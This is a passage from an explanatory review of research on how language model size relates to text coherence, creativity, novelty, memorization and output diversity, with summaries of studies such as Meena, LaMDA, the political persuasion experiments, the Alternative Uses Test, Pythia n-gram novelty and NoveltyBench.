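With top-p sampling, readers would prefer the 1.5B model's text to GPT-2 Small's (124M parameters by a later count) about 60% of the time. Going from 124M to 355M made no difference. Readers would prefer the 774M model to the 355M 54% of the time, and the 1.5B to the 774M 56% of the time. The larger two models used a top-p of 0.95 and the smaller two 0.9, which could account for some of the 774M model's advantage over the 355M. With full sampling, where the settings were identical, readers would prefer the larger model 51%, 56% and 54% of the time for the same three steps up in size.

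Readers would prefer human text to the 1.5B model's only 53% of the time. Scarecrow's workers found many faults in text from the same model, so readers evidently miss a lot when they choose quickly between two passages.

### Sensible and specific replies

The best-known evidence that better prediction leads to more coherent writing comes from Google's chatbot Meena. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) had crowd workers judge whether each reply made sense in its conversation. A reply failed if it was confusing, illogical, factually wrong or inconsistent with an earlier statement. If it passed, the workers judged whether it was specific. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis" but would fit almost any conversation, while a remark about Roger Federer is specific.

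The second question prevents a model from scoring well with bland replies, which can rate highly on coherence alone. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70% for sensibleness, while DialoGPT, a chatbot with 762 million parameters, scored 62%. None of the program's replies were specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's.

The researchers averaged the two percentages and compared the result with perplexity for many versions of Meena. Versions with lower perplexity tended to score higher. On a fixed set of 1,477 conversations, a straight line based on perplexity accounted for 94% of the variation in the human scores (R² = 0.94). When people chatted freely with the models, it accounted for 93%. All versions used the same sampling method, which drew 20 replies at a temperature of 0.88 and kept the most probable one.

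This is strong evidence that prediction and basic coherence improve together, but it doesn't measure the effect of size. The versions differed in their number of layers and attention heads, which affect size, but also in architecture, training time and type of training target, so a model could have lower perplexity without being larger. The best version, with 2.6 billion parameters, averaged 72%, compared with 86% for people. Adiwardana and colleagues said it was unclear whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities.

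*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes an exception. Before their final training, a chatbot with 9.4 billion parameters had a lower perplexity on held-out conversations than one with 2.7 billion (12.2 against 13.3). But when judges compared the two after that training, they found the smaller one more engaging 56% of the time. That margin could easily be due to chance if the comparison had about 140 trials, as the study's preliminary ones did. Reply length had a much clearer effect. When the researchers made the 2.7B model's replies at least 20 tokens long, judges preferred them to its unconstrained replies 83% of the time.

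Google later tested larger models on the same 1,477 conversations. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) added a third rating for replies that were likely to catch someone's attention or were unexpected, witty or insightful. These are the results for the models before post-training.

| Parameters | Sensible | Specific | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 76.6% | 46.5% | 10.8% |
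| 8 billion | 79.1% | 46.5% | 11.3% |
| 137 billion | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% |

The 137B model's replies were sensible only 1.1 percentage points more often than the 8B model's, even though it was 17 times as large and had trained on nearly six times as much text. With 1,477 replies per model, each percentage has a standard error of about one point, so that difference could be chance. The 3.6-point gain across the full range of model sizes is less likely to be. Thoppilan's team raised the largest model's score to 92.3% with post-training, so there was still room for improvement when the gains from size slowed.

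### Political messages from 24 models

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on how text affects its readers. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, they had 24 models argue for positions on ten US political issues, such as abolishing the electoral college. Twenty-two were open models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, all given the same post-training on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, leading commercial models at the time.

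Each model wrote three messages per issue, for a total of 720. The researchers randomly assigned 25,982 US adults to read one of these messages, a human-written message, or nothing. Participants then rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. The researchers measured persuasiveness as the difference in agreement between people who read a message and people who read nothing.

On average, a model's message moved opinion by 5.8 points. The effect grew by about 0.9 points with each doubling of model size (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of size). At that rate, a 300B model would be 4.7 points more persuasive than a 7B one, but the two commercial models, both probably at least 40 times the size of Qwen1.5-7B, were not significantly more persuasive than it. A curve that levels off at large sizes fitted the results better. The researchers extended this curve and predicted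 that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than one with 300 billion.

To explain why larger models were more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message one point for being mostly legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing for the assigned side. Models that averaged two points or fewer were not persuasive, and persuasiveness rose sharply between 2.5 and 3. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer had a significant effect. Message length, vocabulary, reading level, and moral or emotional language did not predict persuasiveness. The larger models seem to have done better mainly because they more reliably wrote a coherent argument for the assigned position.

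*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the smallest model's messages were off-topic and incoherent. At the other end of the range, both commercial models had perfect scores on these three criteria, leaving no room for improvement.

The explanation is tentative because the researchers did not assign coherence at random, so its apparent effect could come from some other quality they did not measure. A clumsy message can also contain a convincing argument, so persuasiveness is an imperfect measure of writing quality. The result may still extend beyond single messages. A follow-up, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested conversations with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Model size wasn't the main influence on persuasiveness in that study either, according to the University of Oxford's *Study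 reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025).

### Where the gains flatten

Improvement seems to stop at a smaller model size when the test is less demanding. A political message gets full marks for coherence if it is readable, stays on topic and takes the assigned side. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were already about as persuasive as much larger ones. Scarecrow's workers looked for subtler faults and still found fewer impossible events and confused sentences in GPT-3's text than in text from the 1.5B models.

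In the GPT-3 family, the ability to stay on topic and make basic sense probably improves quickly among the smaller models, while common sense and factual accuracy keep improving up to 175B. Basic coherence could keep improving past 7B in these models, because the newer models in the persuasion study were trained on much more text and had post-training. Human readers have not confirmed that larger models repeat or contradict themselves less, even within a single paragraph.

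## Ratings and tests of creativity

Marking errors and rating coherence can't test whether larger GPT-3 models write more creatively. On that question, Brown and colleagues offered only the four poems in the style of Wallace Stevens. They gave the 175B model a poem by C. P. Cavafy and one by John Ashbery, followed by the title "Shadows on the Way" and Stevens's name, and the model wrote the rest. One of the resulting poems lists the colors its speaker must think in, another describes a small town where everybody knows everybody's quarrels, and a third repeats the line "One will be taken" until it sounds like a threat.

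People who call the larger GPT-3 models more creative are inferring it from their better predictions and more convincing news articles, because they have no creativity ratings and no poems by smaller models to compare. Psychologists have tests that measure creativity more directly, and researchers have since given several of these tests to language models.

### Unusual uses for a tin can

In the Alternative Uses Test, test-takers list as many creative uses as possible for an everyday object. *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test* (Stevenson, Smal and colleagues, 2022) compared answers from 42 students at the University of Amsterdam with answers from 144 runs of GPT-3. The objects were a book, a fork and a tin can, and the students had two minutes for each. One student suggested keeping a tin can "as a reminder of Andy Warhol". GPT-3's ideas included planting a herb garden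 in one and turning one into a night light.

Two trained judges rated the answers from 1 to 5 for originality, usefulness and surprise, without knowing which came from GPT-3. The researchers had first translated the students' answers from Dutch and removed stock phrases that might identify the model. The students scored higher on originality and, narrowly, on surprise. GPT-3 scored higher on usefulness, and its lead was about three times the students' lead on originality. In both groups, the more original answers tended to be less useful, with a correlation of −0.56 for the students and −0.61 for GPT-3.

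The study almost certainly used text-davinci-002, a post-trained model from the GPT-3.5 series, rather than one of the original eight GPT-3 models. The paper calls it davinci-002, but OpenAI didn't release the base model of that name until 2023. The researchers chose the model after a pilot that compared GPT-3 engines, and the pilot's scores are in an online archive rather than the paper. No published study seems to have given a creative task to ada, babbage, curie and davinci and compared the results.

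A comparison of GPT-3 model sizes on the Alternative Uses Test would need to check for memorized answers. When Stevenson and colleagues tried other creativity tests on GPT-3, some of its responses seemed to come word for word from journal articles or test manuals. Larger models can memorize more, so a larger model might score higher only because it had memorized more of the test. A small base model might also fail because it didn't produce a list of uses at all.

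### Ten unrelated words

The Divergent Association Task is simpler to score. It asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a computer measures how far apart their meanings are. Each word has a vector, a list of numbers derived from the company the word keeps in ordinary text, and words with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the average distance over all pairs among the first seven valid words:

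DAT = 100 × average of (1 − cos(v_i, v_j))

Here v_i and v_j are the vectors of two different words, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the distance is 0.30 between "fork" and "spoon", 0.95 between "fork" and "theorem", and 0.94 between "spoon" and "theorem". A list of just those three words would score 73, and replacing "spoon" with a word unrelated to forks would raise the score.

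*Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) gave the task to five chatbots and compared them with 8,572 people. When the models always chose their most likely token, GPT-4 scored 89.1, higher than 96% of the people, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 80.8, a little above the human average. Three open models with 30, 13 and 6 billion parameters scored lower, roughly in proportion to their size. This is weak evidence for an effect of size, because the three models had different developers and training. Chen and Ding also suspected that the 30B model beat the 13B one partly by choosing rarer words, whose vectors are less reliable.

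A bigger problem with the task is that a program picking nouns at random from a dictionary database scored higher than most of the people and most of the models. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) repeated the test on newer models, using a method of computing word vectors that handles rare words better. None of the model families beat random nouns at any temperature. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a list is inventive or meaningless.

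To fix this, Nakajima and colleagues added a cue word. The ten nouns must still differ from one another, but each must also relate to the cue. For the cue "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave words including "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". The researchers scored novelty as before and measured appropriateness by how close the words were to the cue. On this version, the smaller model families often scored as the most creative, while more advanced ones stayed closer to the cue and produced less varied lists. The researchers suspect that training and alignment push models toward safe answers. If post-training is the main cause, the finding is weak evidence about the GPT-3 base models.

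### Stories marked by professional writers

Listing words or uses for a fork is very different from writing fiction. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) developed the Torrance Test of Creative Writing to assess finished stories. Its four categories are fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration, taken from an older psychological test by Ellis Paul Torrance. (Fluency here means producing many ideas, not writing smooth sentences.) Eight creative writing experts helped turn these categories into 14 yes-or-no questions about a story.

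Ten other experts, including professors, literary agents and students on graduate writing programs, then applied the tests to 48 stories averaging 1,400 words. Professional writers had written 12 of the stories, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had each written 12 based on the same plots. Three experts judged each story. The professionals' stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, compared with about 30% for Claude's and 9% for ChatGPT's.

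These were leading chatbots of 2023, and their successors are far stronger, so the gap between models and professionals is out of date. The models ranked differently depending on which part of creativity was tested. GPT-4 was the most likely of the three to pass the originality tests, while Claude was the most likely to pass the tests under the other three headings. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not compare model sizes, and could not have done so properly, because the companies had not disclosed them.

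### Creativity across sizes in one model family

The nearest substitute for the missing GPT-3 study is a comparison within another family. *Playing with Words* reports scores for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, as the baseline for a new training method. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) gives these figures for the models as Alibaba released them:

| Measure | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
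|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses, creativity | 2.50 | 2.86 | 3.37 |
| Alternative Uses, coherence | 4.57 | 4.87 | 4.88 |
| Writing task (CWT), creativity | 2.28 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Writing task (CWT), coherence | 4.06 | 4.44 | 4.70 |
| EQ-Bench, creativity | 31.4 | 39.3 | 48.2 |

No score falls as size increases, which is good support for the average trend among small models. But creativity and coherence don't rise together. Between the 4B and 8B models, creativity on the Alternative Uses task rose by half a point while coherence hardly changed. On the writing task, coherence improved but the creativity score stayed the same.

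*What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models, including four sizes of Qwen2.5. The models answered trivia questions, wrote code, told stories of 500 to 900 words and invented solutions to practical problems. An AI judge scored the stories for originality, surprise and usefulness, which for fiction meant coherence and fit with the prompt. The table shows those scores out of 100, the average for stories, and a combined score for all four tasks. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

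| Model | Originality | Surprise | Usefulness | Story average | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4 | 39.9 | 52.7 | 48.7 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.9 | 40.5 | 55.1 | 52.5 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.4 | 34.3 | 48.6 | 48.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.2 | 31.6 | 44.7 | 47.5 | 35.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.3 | 71.2 | 78.7 | 77.9 | 54.3 |

The combined score rose from 7B to 14B parameters and then stayed flat. He et al. concluded that creativity does not increase steadily with size. At 32B parameters, the reasoning model beat the ordinary one by 19 points, more than five times the difference between the 7B and 72B models. Size still seemed to help among reasoning models, since Qwen3-235B scored 58.3 and Qwen3-8B scored 40.2.

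The flat combined score is less informative than it looks because, in the trivia and coding tasks, the study measured surprise by having each model estimate the probability that its own correct answers were correct. A confident model got a low surprise score. On trivia, the 72B model was right more often than the 7B model (76% against 53%), but its surprise score was only 6.7, compared with 19.5. The 72B model scored lower because it was more confident in its correct answers, which has nothing to do with creative writing.

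The story scores are more relevant. Originality rises with every increase in model size, as expected, but the 72B model's stories got the lowest marks for coherence and fit. This is the opposite of the usual worry that large models write coherent clichés. It also seems to conflict with the study of twenty-step stories, in which consistency rose on average with size in the same model family. The prompt asked for stories that avoided clichés and included one non-obvious turn, which may have led to riskier plots from the larger models. The judge may also have been wrong.

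Less controlled comparisons give mixed results. *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (2024) tested how well models find unusual solutions to coding problems and concluded that larger models are generally more creative, though not without limit. But it counted Llama2-70B among the smaller models and Llama3-70B among the leaders, although both have 70 billion parameters. *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models* (2024) gave six models a written test based on Torrance's, scored by GPT-4, and found that the type of model mattered but the parameter count had no decisive influence.

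Human ratings of base models, which have the same kind of training as GPT-3, are rarer. The best are for Google's LaMDA. Even before post-training, people rated the largest model's replies as interesting more often than the smallest model's. However, a witty reply in a chat is a modest form of creativity, and the largest model had also trained on more text.

### Movie synopses by a small model

*Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (Marco, Rello and Gonzalo, 2024), the paper most often cited for the view that small models are more creative, reports two studies. The researchers trained BART-large, a model with about 400 million parameters, on some 42,000 movie titles and synopses, then had it write synopses for titles it hadn't seen.

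In the first study, readers used a scale of 0 to 4 to rate six qualities of BART's synopses and the real ones, which mostly came from Wikipedia and movie databases. BART averaged 2.11 and the human writers 1.85. BART scored higher on every quality except creativity, where it scored 1.41 and the humans 1.46, a difference that could easily be chance. Readers saw no text by a larger model, so these ratings can't show that small models beat large ones.

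The second study brought in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. A linguist examined 60 synopses from each of the three models and recorded several features.

| Feature | BART | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising associations | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| At least one cliché phrase | 83% | 100% | 27% |
| No internal contradiction | 68% | 95% | 100% |
| No internal contradiction, longest quarter | 33% | 100% | 100% |

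The claim about creativity rests on the first row, which amounts to nine synopses by BART, two by GPT-3.5 and one by GPT-4o. (The paper's discussion puts GPT-3.5 at 2%, but two out of 60 is 3.3%.) If BART and GPT-3.5 were equally likely to produce such associations, a split at least as uneven as nine to two would occur about 5% of the time. The second row favors GPT-4o, which used far fewer clichés than BART. Whether the large model is less original depends on whether originality means making odd connections or avoiding stock phrases.

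Some of BART's surprises may also be mistakes. In one of its synopses, a character's father dies in a car accident and later gets married. A model that doesn't keep its plot consistent will produce unlikely combinations more often, and a reader may find a few of them funny or fresh. Marco and colleagues similarly suggest that small models depart from predictable patterns because they reproduce them less exactly. The smaller GPT-3 models would then be more surprising for the same reason that they are less coherent.

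The comparison doesn't isolate size. BART has a different design from the GPT models and was trained specifically on synopses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had general post-training and were given only a one-line request to invent a synopsis. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that a more careful prompt might have changed the GPT models' results. He and colleagues found that every model they tried wrote stories their judge scored as more creative when the prompt explicitly asked for creativity.

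### What readers reward when asked about creativity

Human ratings don't easily solve these problems, because readers don't agree on what they are rating. Marco and colleagues deliberately gave their 68 readers no definition of creativity and afterwards asked what had influenced their scores. Twenty-one readers mentioned style, including vocabulary, cohesion and fluency. Another 21 mentioned how original or predictable the story was, and 22 didn't answer.

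Readers usually considered the creative synopses relevant to the title (a correlation of 0.69) and informative (0.60) as well. Creativity ratings also correlated at about 0.4 with ratings for correct grammar and for making sense. A larger model could therefore score higher on creativity by writing more fluently and keeping to its subject, even if its text contained no new ideas.

Readers' beliefs about the author also affect their ratings. The 68 readers formed three groups, and the main results come only from the first, which had 21 people. The researchers told another group that a computer had written every synopsis. That group rated the same texts as more creative than the first group did, giving the human texts 1.76 instead of 1.46 and the BART texts 1.72 instead of 1.41. This increase was about six times the difference between BART and the human writers. Ratings from two studies are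 therefore hard to compare unless readers received the same information.

Training and clear criteria help judges agree, but only to a degree. In the Alternative Uses study, the two judges' agreement on originality was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.78 once the researchers removed invalid answers. The experts who applied the Torrance writing test agreed only moderately on single questions, with a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their total scores for whole stories matched more closely, with a correlation of 0.69, because disagreements on separate questions partly cancel out.

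Even a fairly large study can miss a real difference in creativity. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 441 ratings from 115 people on 200 short stories. Half the stories came from a Reddit writing forum and half from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a scale from 1 to 5, the human stories averaged 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, each with a standard error of 0.09. With errors of that size, the averages of two groups of 100 stories must differ by about 0.25 points to be distinguishable from chance, and two GPT-3 models of neighboring sizes could well differ by less.

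### AI judges

Because human ratings are expensive, many studies use a language model instead, as He and colleagues did for their stories. Chakrabarty and colleagues had already found that verdicts from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude had almost no correlation with the experts'. Two studies from August 2026 tested newer models as judges.

Tutone and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B rate the same 200 stories on 11 qualities, without telling it who had written them. It gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity, while the human stories averaged 4.90. Because the AI stories all got the same score, these ratings can't be used to rank the models that wrote them or to detect an effect of model size.

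On the human stories, the judge's scores varied enough to compare with people's. The Kendall rank correlation between the two was 0.31 for elaboration (how richly detailed a story was), 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. People's creativity scores correlated with novelty, originality and surprise, while the judge's correlated mainly with elaboration. A model that writes more description would therefore score well with such a judge, even if its plots were familiar.

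In *CLIN* by Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), seven AI judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated 200 short literary texts in Persian, many of them a single sentence. Five people had rated the same texts. The table gives the average rank correlation between the AI judges' ratings and the people's.

| Quality | Texts by people | Texts by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
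| Creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The judges did better on originality, which has a narrower definition, than on creativity as a whole. They agreed less with people on creativity when rating the model's texts, the kind needed to compare model sizes. Showing a judge examples of human scores didn't help, nor did asking it to compare each text with a reference.

Disagreement among the human raters accounts for part of the mismatch. If the scores of any two readers have a correlation of r, the average of k readers has a reliability of

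R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

and even a perfect judge's correlation with that average would be only about √R. If r is 0.3, the limit is 0.68 with two readers and 0.83 with five. Tutone and colleagues had about two ratings per story, so noise may have hidden some of their judge's skill. Modarres and colleagues had five per text, and correlations of 0.20 and 0.34 are too far below 0.83 for noise to be the main explanation.

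Both studies used judge models older than the best models of late 2026, and Tutone and colleagues tried only one. Stronger models may judge better. But the published comparisons of creativity across model sizes mostly relied on judges about as good as these or weaker, so small differences in their scores, such as the four-point fall in story scores from Qwen2.5-14B to 32B, deserve little weight.

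### Better overall and less original

A model can win on overall quality and lose on originality because an overall rating adds up several qualities. BART beat the human writers by 14% across six ratings while trailing slightly in creativity, which was only one of the six. The Alternative Uses results allow a more exact calculation. Suppose the overall score gives originality a weight of w and usefulness the remaining 1 − w. In the researchers' statistical model, GPT-3 was 0.55 ahead on usefulness and 0.17 behind on originality, so it wins overall if

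0.55 × (1 − w) > 0.17 × w

which is true for any w below about 0.76. Stevenson and colleagues considered the students more creative, on the grounds that originality generally counts for more. By this formula it would have to count for more than three times as much as usefulness. Someone who insists that an idea must first be original, however useful it is, would reject the formula and side with the students.

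The AI judge rated Qwen2.5-72B's stories as more original than Qwen2.5-7B's but worse overall, because they lost more on surprise and coherence than they gained on originality. For GPT-3, the other kinds of evidence suggest that coherence improves with size, so readers giving each story a single score for quality would probably prefer the 175B model's stories to the 13B model's, even if the two models were equally original.

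## Measured novelty and variety

Researchers can measure two aspects of originality by counting, without relying on readers' ratings of creativity. Novelty is how far a text departs from existing text, and diversity is how much a model's outputs for the same prompt differ from one another.

### New sequences and different stories

Suppose the only existing text is "The old lighthouse stood alone on the cliff", and a model writes "The old lighthouse stood empty on the cliff." The model's sentence has seven pairs of neighboring words, and two of them, "stood empty" and "empty on", are new, so its novelty for two-word sequences is 2/7, or 29%. Novelty rises to 50% for three-word sequences, 80% for four and 100% for five, so a novelty score means little without the sequence length. Researchers call a sequence of n words or tokens an n-gram.

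Diversity can only be measured across several outputs. If a model writes ten lighthouse stories, and eight are about a widowed keeper, one about smugglers and one about a shipwreck, it has told three different stories. A model that copied ten different published stories would do well on diversity and badly on novelty, while one that wrote ten versions of a single new plot would do the opposite.

Gibberish scores well on measures of both novelty and variety. Shuffling "The old lighthouse stood alone on the cliff" into "Cliff the alone lighthouse on old stood the" makes all seven pairs of adjacent words new, and ten random shuffles would nearly all differ from one another. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) point out in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* that a model could produce a new four-word sequence by writing "n-gram" four times in a row. Weak models write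 more nonsense than strong ones, so a fair comparison of model sizes has to check quality as well.

### Copying from the training text

Measuring how much a model copies requires its training text, and OpenAI has not released GPT-3's. Merrill and his co-authors used Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. The GPT-3 family also has eight sizes, all trained on the same body of text.

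Each model wrote 500 documents of 1,000 tokens with no prompt, sampling from its full probability distribution. For every token, the researchers found the longest sequence ending there that also occurs in the Pile's 334 billion tokens. They then averaged these lengths, and a higher average means more copying. In the lighthouse sentence, counting words instead of tokens, the lengths would be 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 1, 2 and 3, for an average of 2.

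| Source of text | Average length of match, in tokens |
|---|---|
| 70M | 4.18 |
| 160M | 4.07 |
| 410M | 4.61 |
| 1B | 5.07 |
| 1.4B | 5.22 |
| 2.8B | 5.18 |
| 6.9B | 5.32 |
| 12B | 6.19 |
| People, writing after the Pile was collected | 4.74 |

Larger models copy longer sequences, with two small reversals. By this measure, the three smallest models copy less than people do and the other five copy more. The 12B model produces more new short sequences than people do, but it also repeats more long ones. Of its two-token sequences, 8% are new, compared with 5% in human text, while 93% of its ten-token sequences are new, compared with 98% in human text.

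Model size has a modest effect. From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, the average match grows by about 0.27 tokens each time model size doubles. At that rate, GPT-3 175B would copy sequences only about 3 tokens longer than those the 125M model copies. Sampling settings matter more. At a temperature of 1.1, the 12B Pythia model's average match fell to 4.34 tokens, close to the smallest models' figures. With top-p at 0.85, which OpenAI also used for its published GPT-3 samples, it rose to 15.02.

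Much of the copying is unrelated to creative writing. For example, one passage the 12B model copied was 64 tokens from a software license that appears about 45,000 times in the Pile. The human comparison texts were Reddit posts and scientific papers, which contain less of this boilerplate, so the comparison may make the larger models look more derivative than they are. Merrill and colleagues did not measure text quality, so some of the small models' novel output may be nonsense.

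### Memorization

A more direct test is to give a model the beginning of a training document and see whether it can recite what follows. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports this test for the GPT-Neo family, four base models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters that were also trained on the Pile. A model passed if it reproduced the document's next 50 tokens exactly while always choosing the most likely token.

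On a sample weighted toward passages that occur many times in the Pile, each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages completed by 19 percentage points. To check that the larger models were remembering the passages and not just predicting them well, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different text. A GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the passages, while a GPT-2 model of similar size completed about 6%, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases.

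In one example, the prompt is a list of quotations that breaks off at "A new idea is first". The 6B model reproduces the rest of the saying, including "condemned as ridiculous, and then dismissed as trivial", and correctly attributes it to William James. The 2.7B model starts the same way but gives a made-up ending and attributes the saying to George Bernard Shaw. The 125M model writes about a man's duty to his fellow man, then repeats "to be a man of principle" over and over. Few readers would rank the 125M model's answer above the 6B model's, but a novelty count would.

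The 19-point figure exaggerates how often a model would copy in ordinary use, because the sample was full of repeated passages and the prompts came straight from the training text. On a random sample of 1,000-token passages, the 6B model completed 7% and the 125M model 4%. Copying also depends heavily on repetition in the training text. Carlini and colleagues repeated the test on OPT, a family of models that, like GPT-3, runs from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. OPT's developers had removed duplicate documents from its training text and changed some of the sources. Larger OPT models still memorized more, but even the 66-billion-parameter model reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did.

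*Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) reports an experiment on Wikipedia articles in which larger models also needed fewer repetitions to memorize 90% of their training text. The larger GPT-3 models have therefore probably memorized more passages, although they are less likely to reproduce one when prompted for a new story than when given the first half of a famous quotation.

### The Creativity Index

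Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, compared text with the wider web instead of one model's training data. They identified every sequence of at least L words that a text shares with a collection of 900 million web documents, and counted the words outside those sequences as unique. In the lighthouse example, only "empty" is unique when L is 3, so the unique share is 1/8. When L is 4, "on the cliff" is too short to count as a match, so the share rises to 1/2. The Creativity Index adds up these shares over a range of values of L. A stricter version also counts close paraphrases as matches.

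The researchers had models continue novels, poems and speeches from an opening sentence. They found no consistent trend across model sizes in two families, LLaMA 2 Chat and Tulu 2 (p = 0.12). Differences at least that large would occur about 12% of the time if size had no effect, but the test may have been too small to detect an effect.

Both families had post-training, which may have hidden an effect of size. In a separate comparison, Lu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered the index by 30% on average. The index also doesn't measure quality, so a model that writes badly could score high.

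### Originality combined with quality

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, added the missing condition. They gave each output an originality score o, the share of its n-grams that are absent from the model's training text, and a quality score q from 0 to 1. They then combined the two as a harmonic mean:

novelty = 2·o·q / (o + q)

The harmonic mean of originality and quality is low if either score is low. Near-gibberish with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.2 would get 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.55. A perfect copy of a great poem would get zero because it has no originality.

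The researchers tested two sizes each of Pythia and OLMo, both model families with public training data. All four were base models, run at a temperature of 1 with five examples in the prompt. The tasks were to complete a simple children's story, write a line of poetry to instructions, and solve a practical problem with everyday objects. GPT-4o rated quality, and its scores correlated with people's at 0.53 to 0.62. The table gives the results for six-item sequences (6-grams).

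| Task | Models | Quality | New 6-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | OLMo, 1B to 7B | 0.614 to 0.766 | 63.1% to 61.9% |
| Story | Pythia, 6.9B to 12B | 0.654 to 0.603 | 75.7% to 76.7% |
| Poetry | OLMo, 1B to 7B | 0.400 to 0.394 | 52.7% to 56.9% |
| Poetry | Pythia, 6.9B to 12B | 0.444 to 0.453 | 70.5% to 75.0% |
| Tool use | OLMo, 1B to 7B | 0.278 to 0.458 | 73.9% to 74.7% |
| Tool use | Pythia, 6.9B to 12B | 0.302 to 0.335 | 86.3% to 86.6% |

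In five of the six comparisons, the larger model's text was slightly more original, and in the sixth it was about one point less original. Quality changed more than originality did, and it accounts for OLMo's higher combined scores on stories and tool use. The larger Pythia model wrote lower-quality stories, which reduced the combined score from 0.67 to 0.62. That model is less than twice the size of the smaller one, so the OLMo results are more informative.

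The paper also makes the stronger claim that the most novel tenth of outputs was always more novel for the larger model. Its figures contradict this for Pythia, where the smaller 6.9B model's top tenth was more novel on poetry at every sequence length tested.

These results seem to conflict with those of Merrill and colleagues, who found that the 12B Pythia model copied longer sequences than the 6.9B. The most likely reason is that the tasks differed. Without a prompt, a model often produces code and legal notices, and a larger model can reproduce more of them. When Padmakumar and colleagues prompted for a story or a line of verse, there was less boilerplate to reproduce, and the larger model's disadvantage disappeared. The prompted results are therefore the better guide to GPT-3's creative writing.

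### Ten answers to one prompt

The strongest evidence against larger models comes from the diversity of their outputs. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 prompts for *NoveltyBench* that people would answer in many different ways, such as requests for a riddle or a story. Each of 20 models answered every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. A classifier then grouped answers so alike that a user who had seen one would gain little from another. For example, it would count two stories with the same plot but different character names as one. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs.

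The researchers also calculated a utility score that gives no credit for repeats. It assumes that a user who has read one answer asks for another with probability p, which they set at 0.8. For k answers with quality scores u_i, the formula is:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × d_i × u_i

Here d_i is 1 if answer i differs from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise. A model that gives the same answer ten times, with a quality of 8 out of 10, gets a utility of 1.8, while one that gives ten different answers, each with a quality of 5, gets 5.

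| Model | Utility out of 10 | Different answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 4.63 | 5.66 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 3.93 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 3.77 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 2.81 | 6.74 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 3.24 | 5.10 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 3.76 | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 2.87 | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 3.39 | 3.20 |

The smallest Gemma model gave almost twice as many different answers as the largest and had higher utility. Among the Llama models, the 1B gave the most varied answers but had the lowest utility, so many of its answers must have been poor, while the 8B had the highest utility. The 405B gave more varied answers than the 70B, perhaps because they come from different releases. Within the 3.1 release, the number of different answers fell from 5.24 for the 8B to 3.20 for the 405B.

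Asked five times to name a gray filly that lives in the mountains, GPT-4o suggested Silver Mist or Silvermist three times and Luna Mist once. Eight of the researchers gave eight different names, including Oolong and Greg. GPT-4o and two other leading models could produce more varied answers but rarely did so unless asked. When Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, the three models roughly matched the variety of the human group.

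All 20 models were post-trained chatbots, so the results can't show whether the larger base models were already less varied or whether post-training reduced variety more in the larger models.

### Stories that resemble one another

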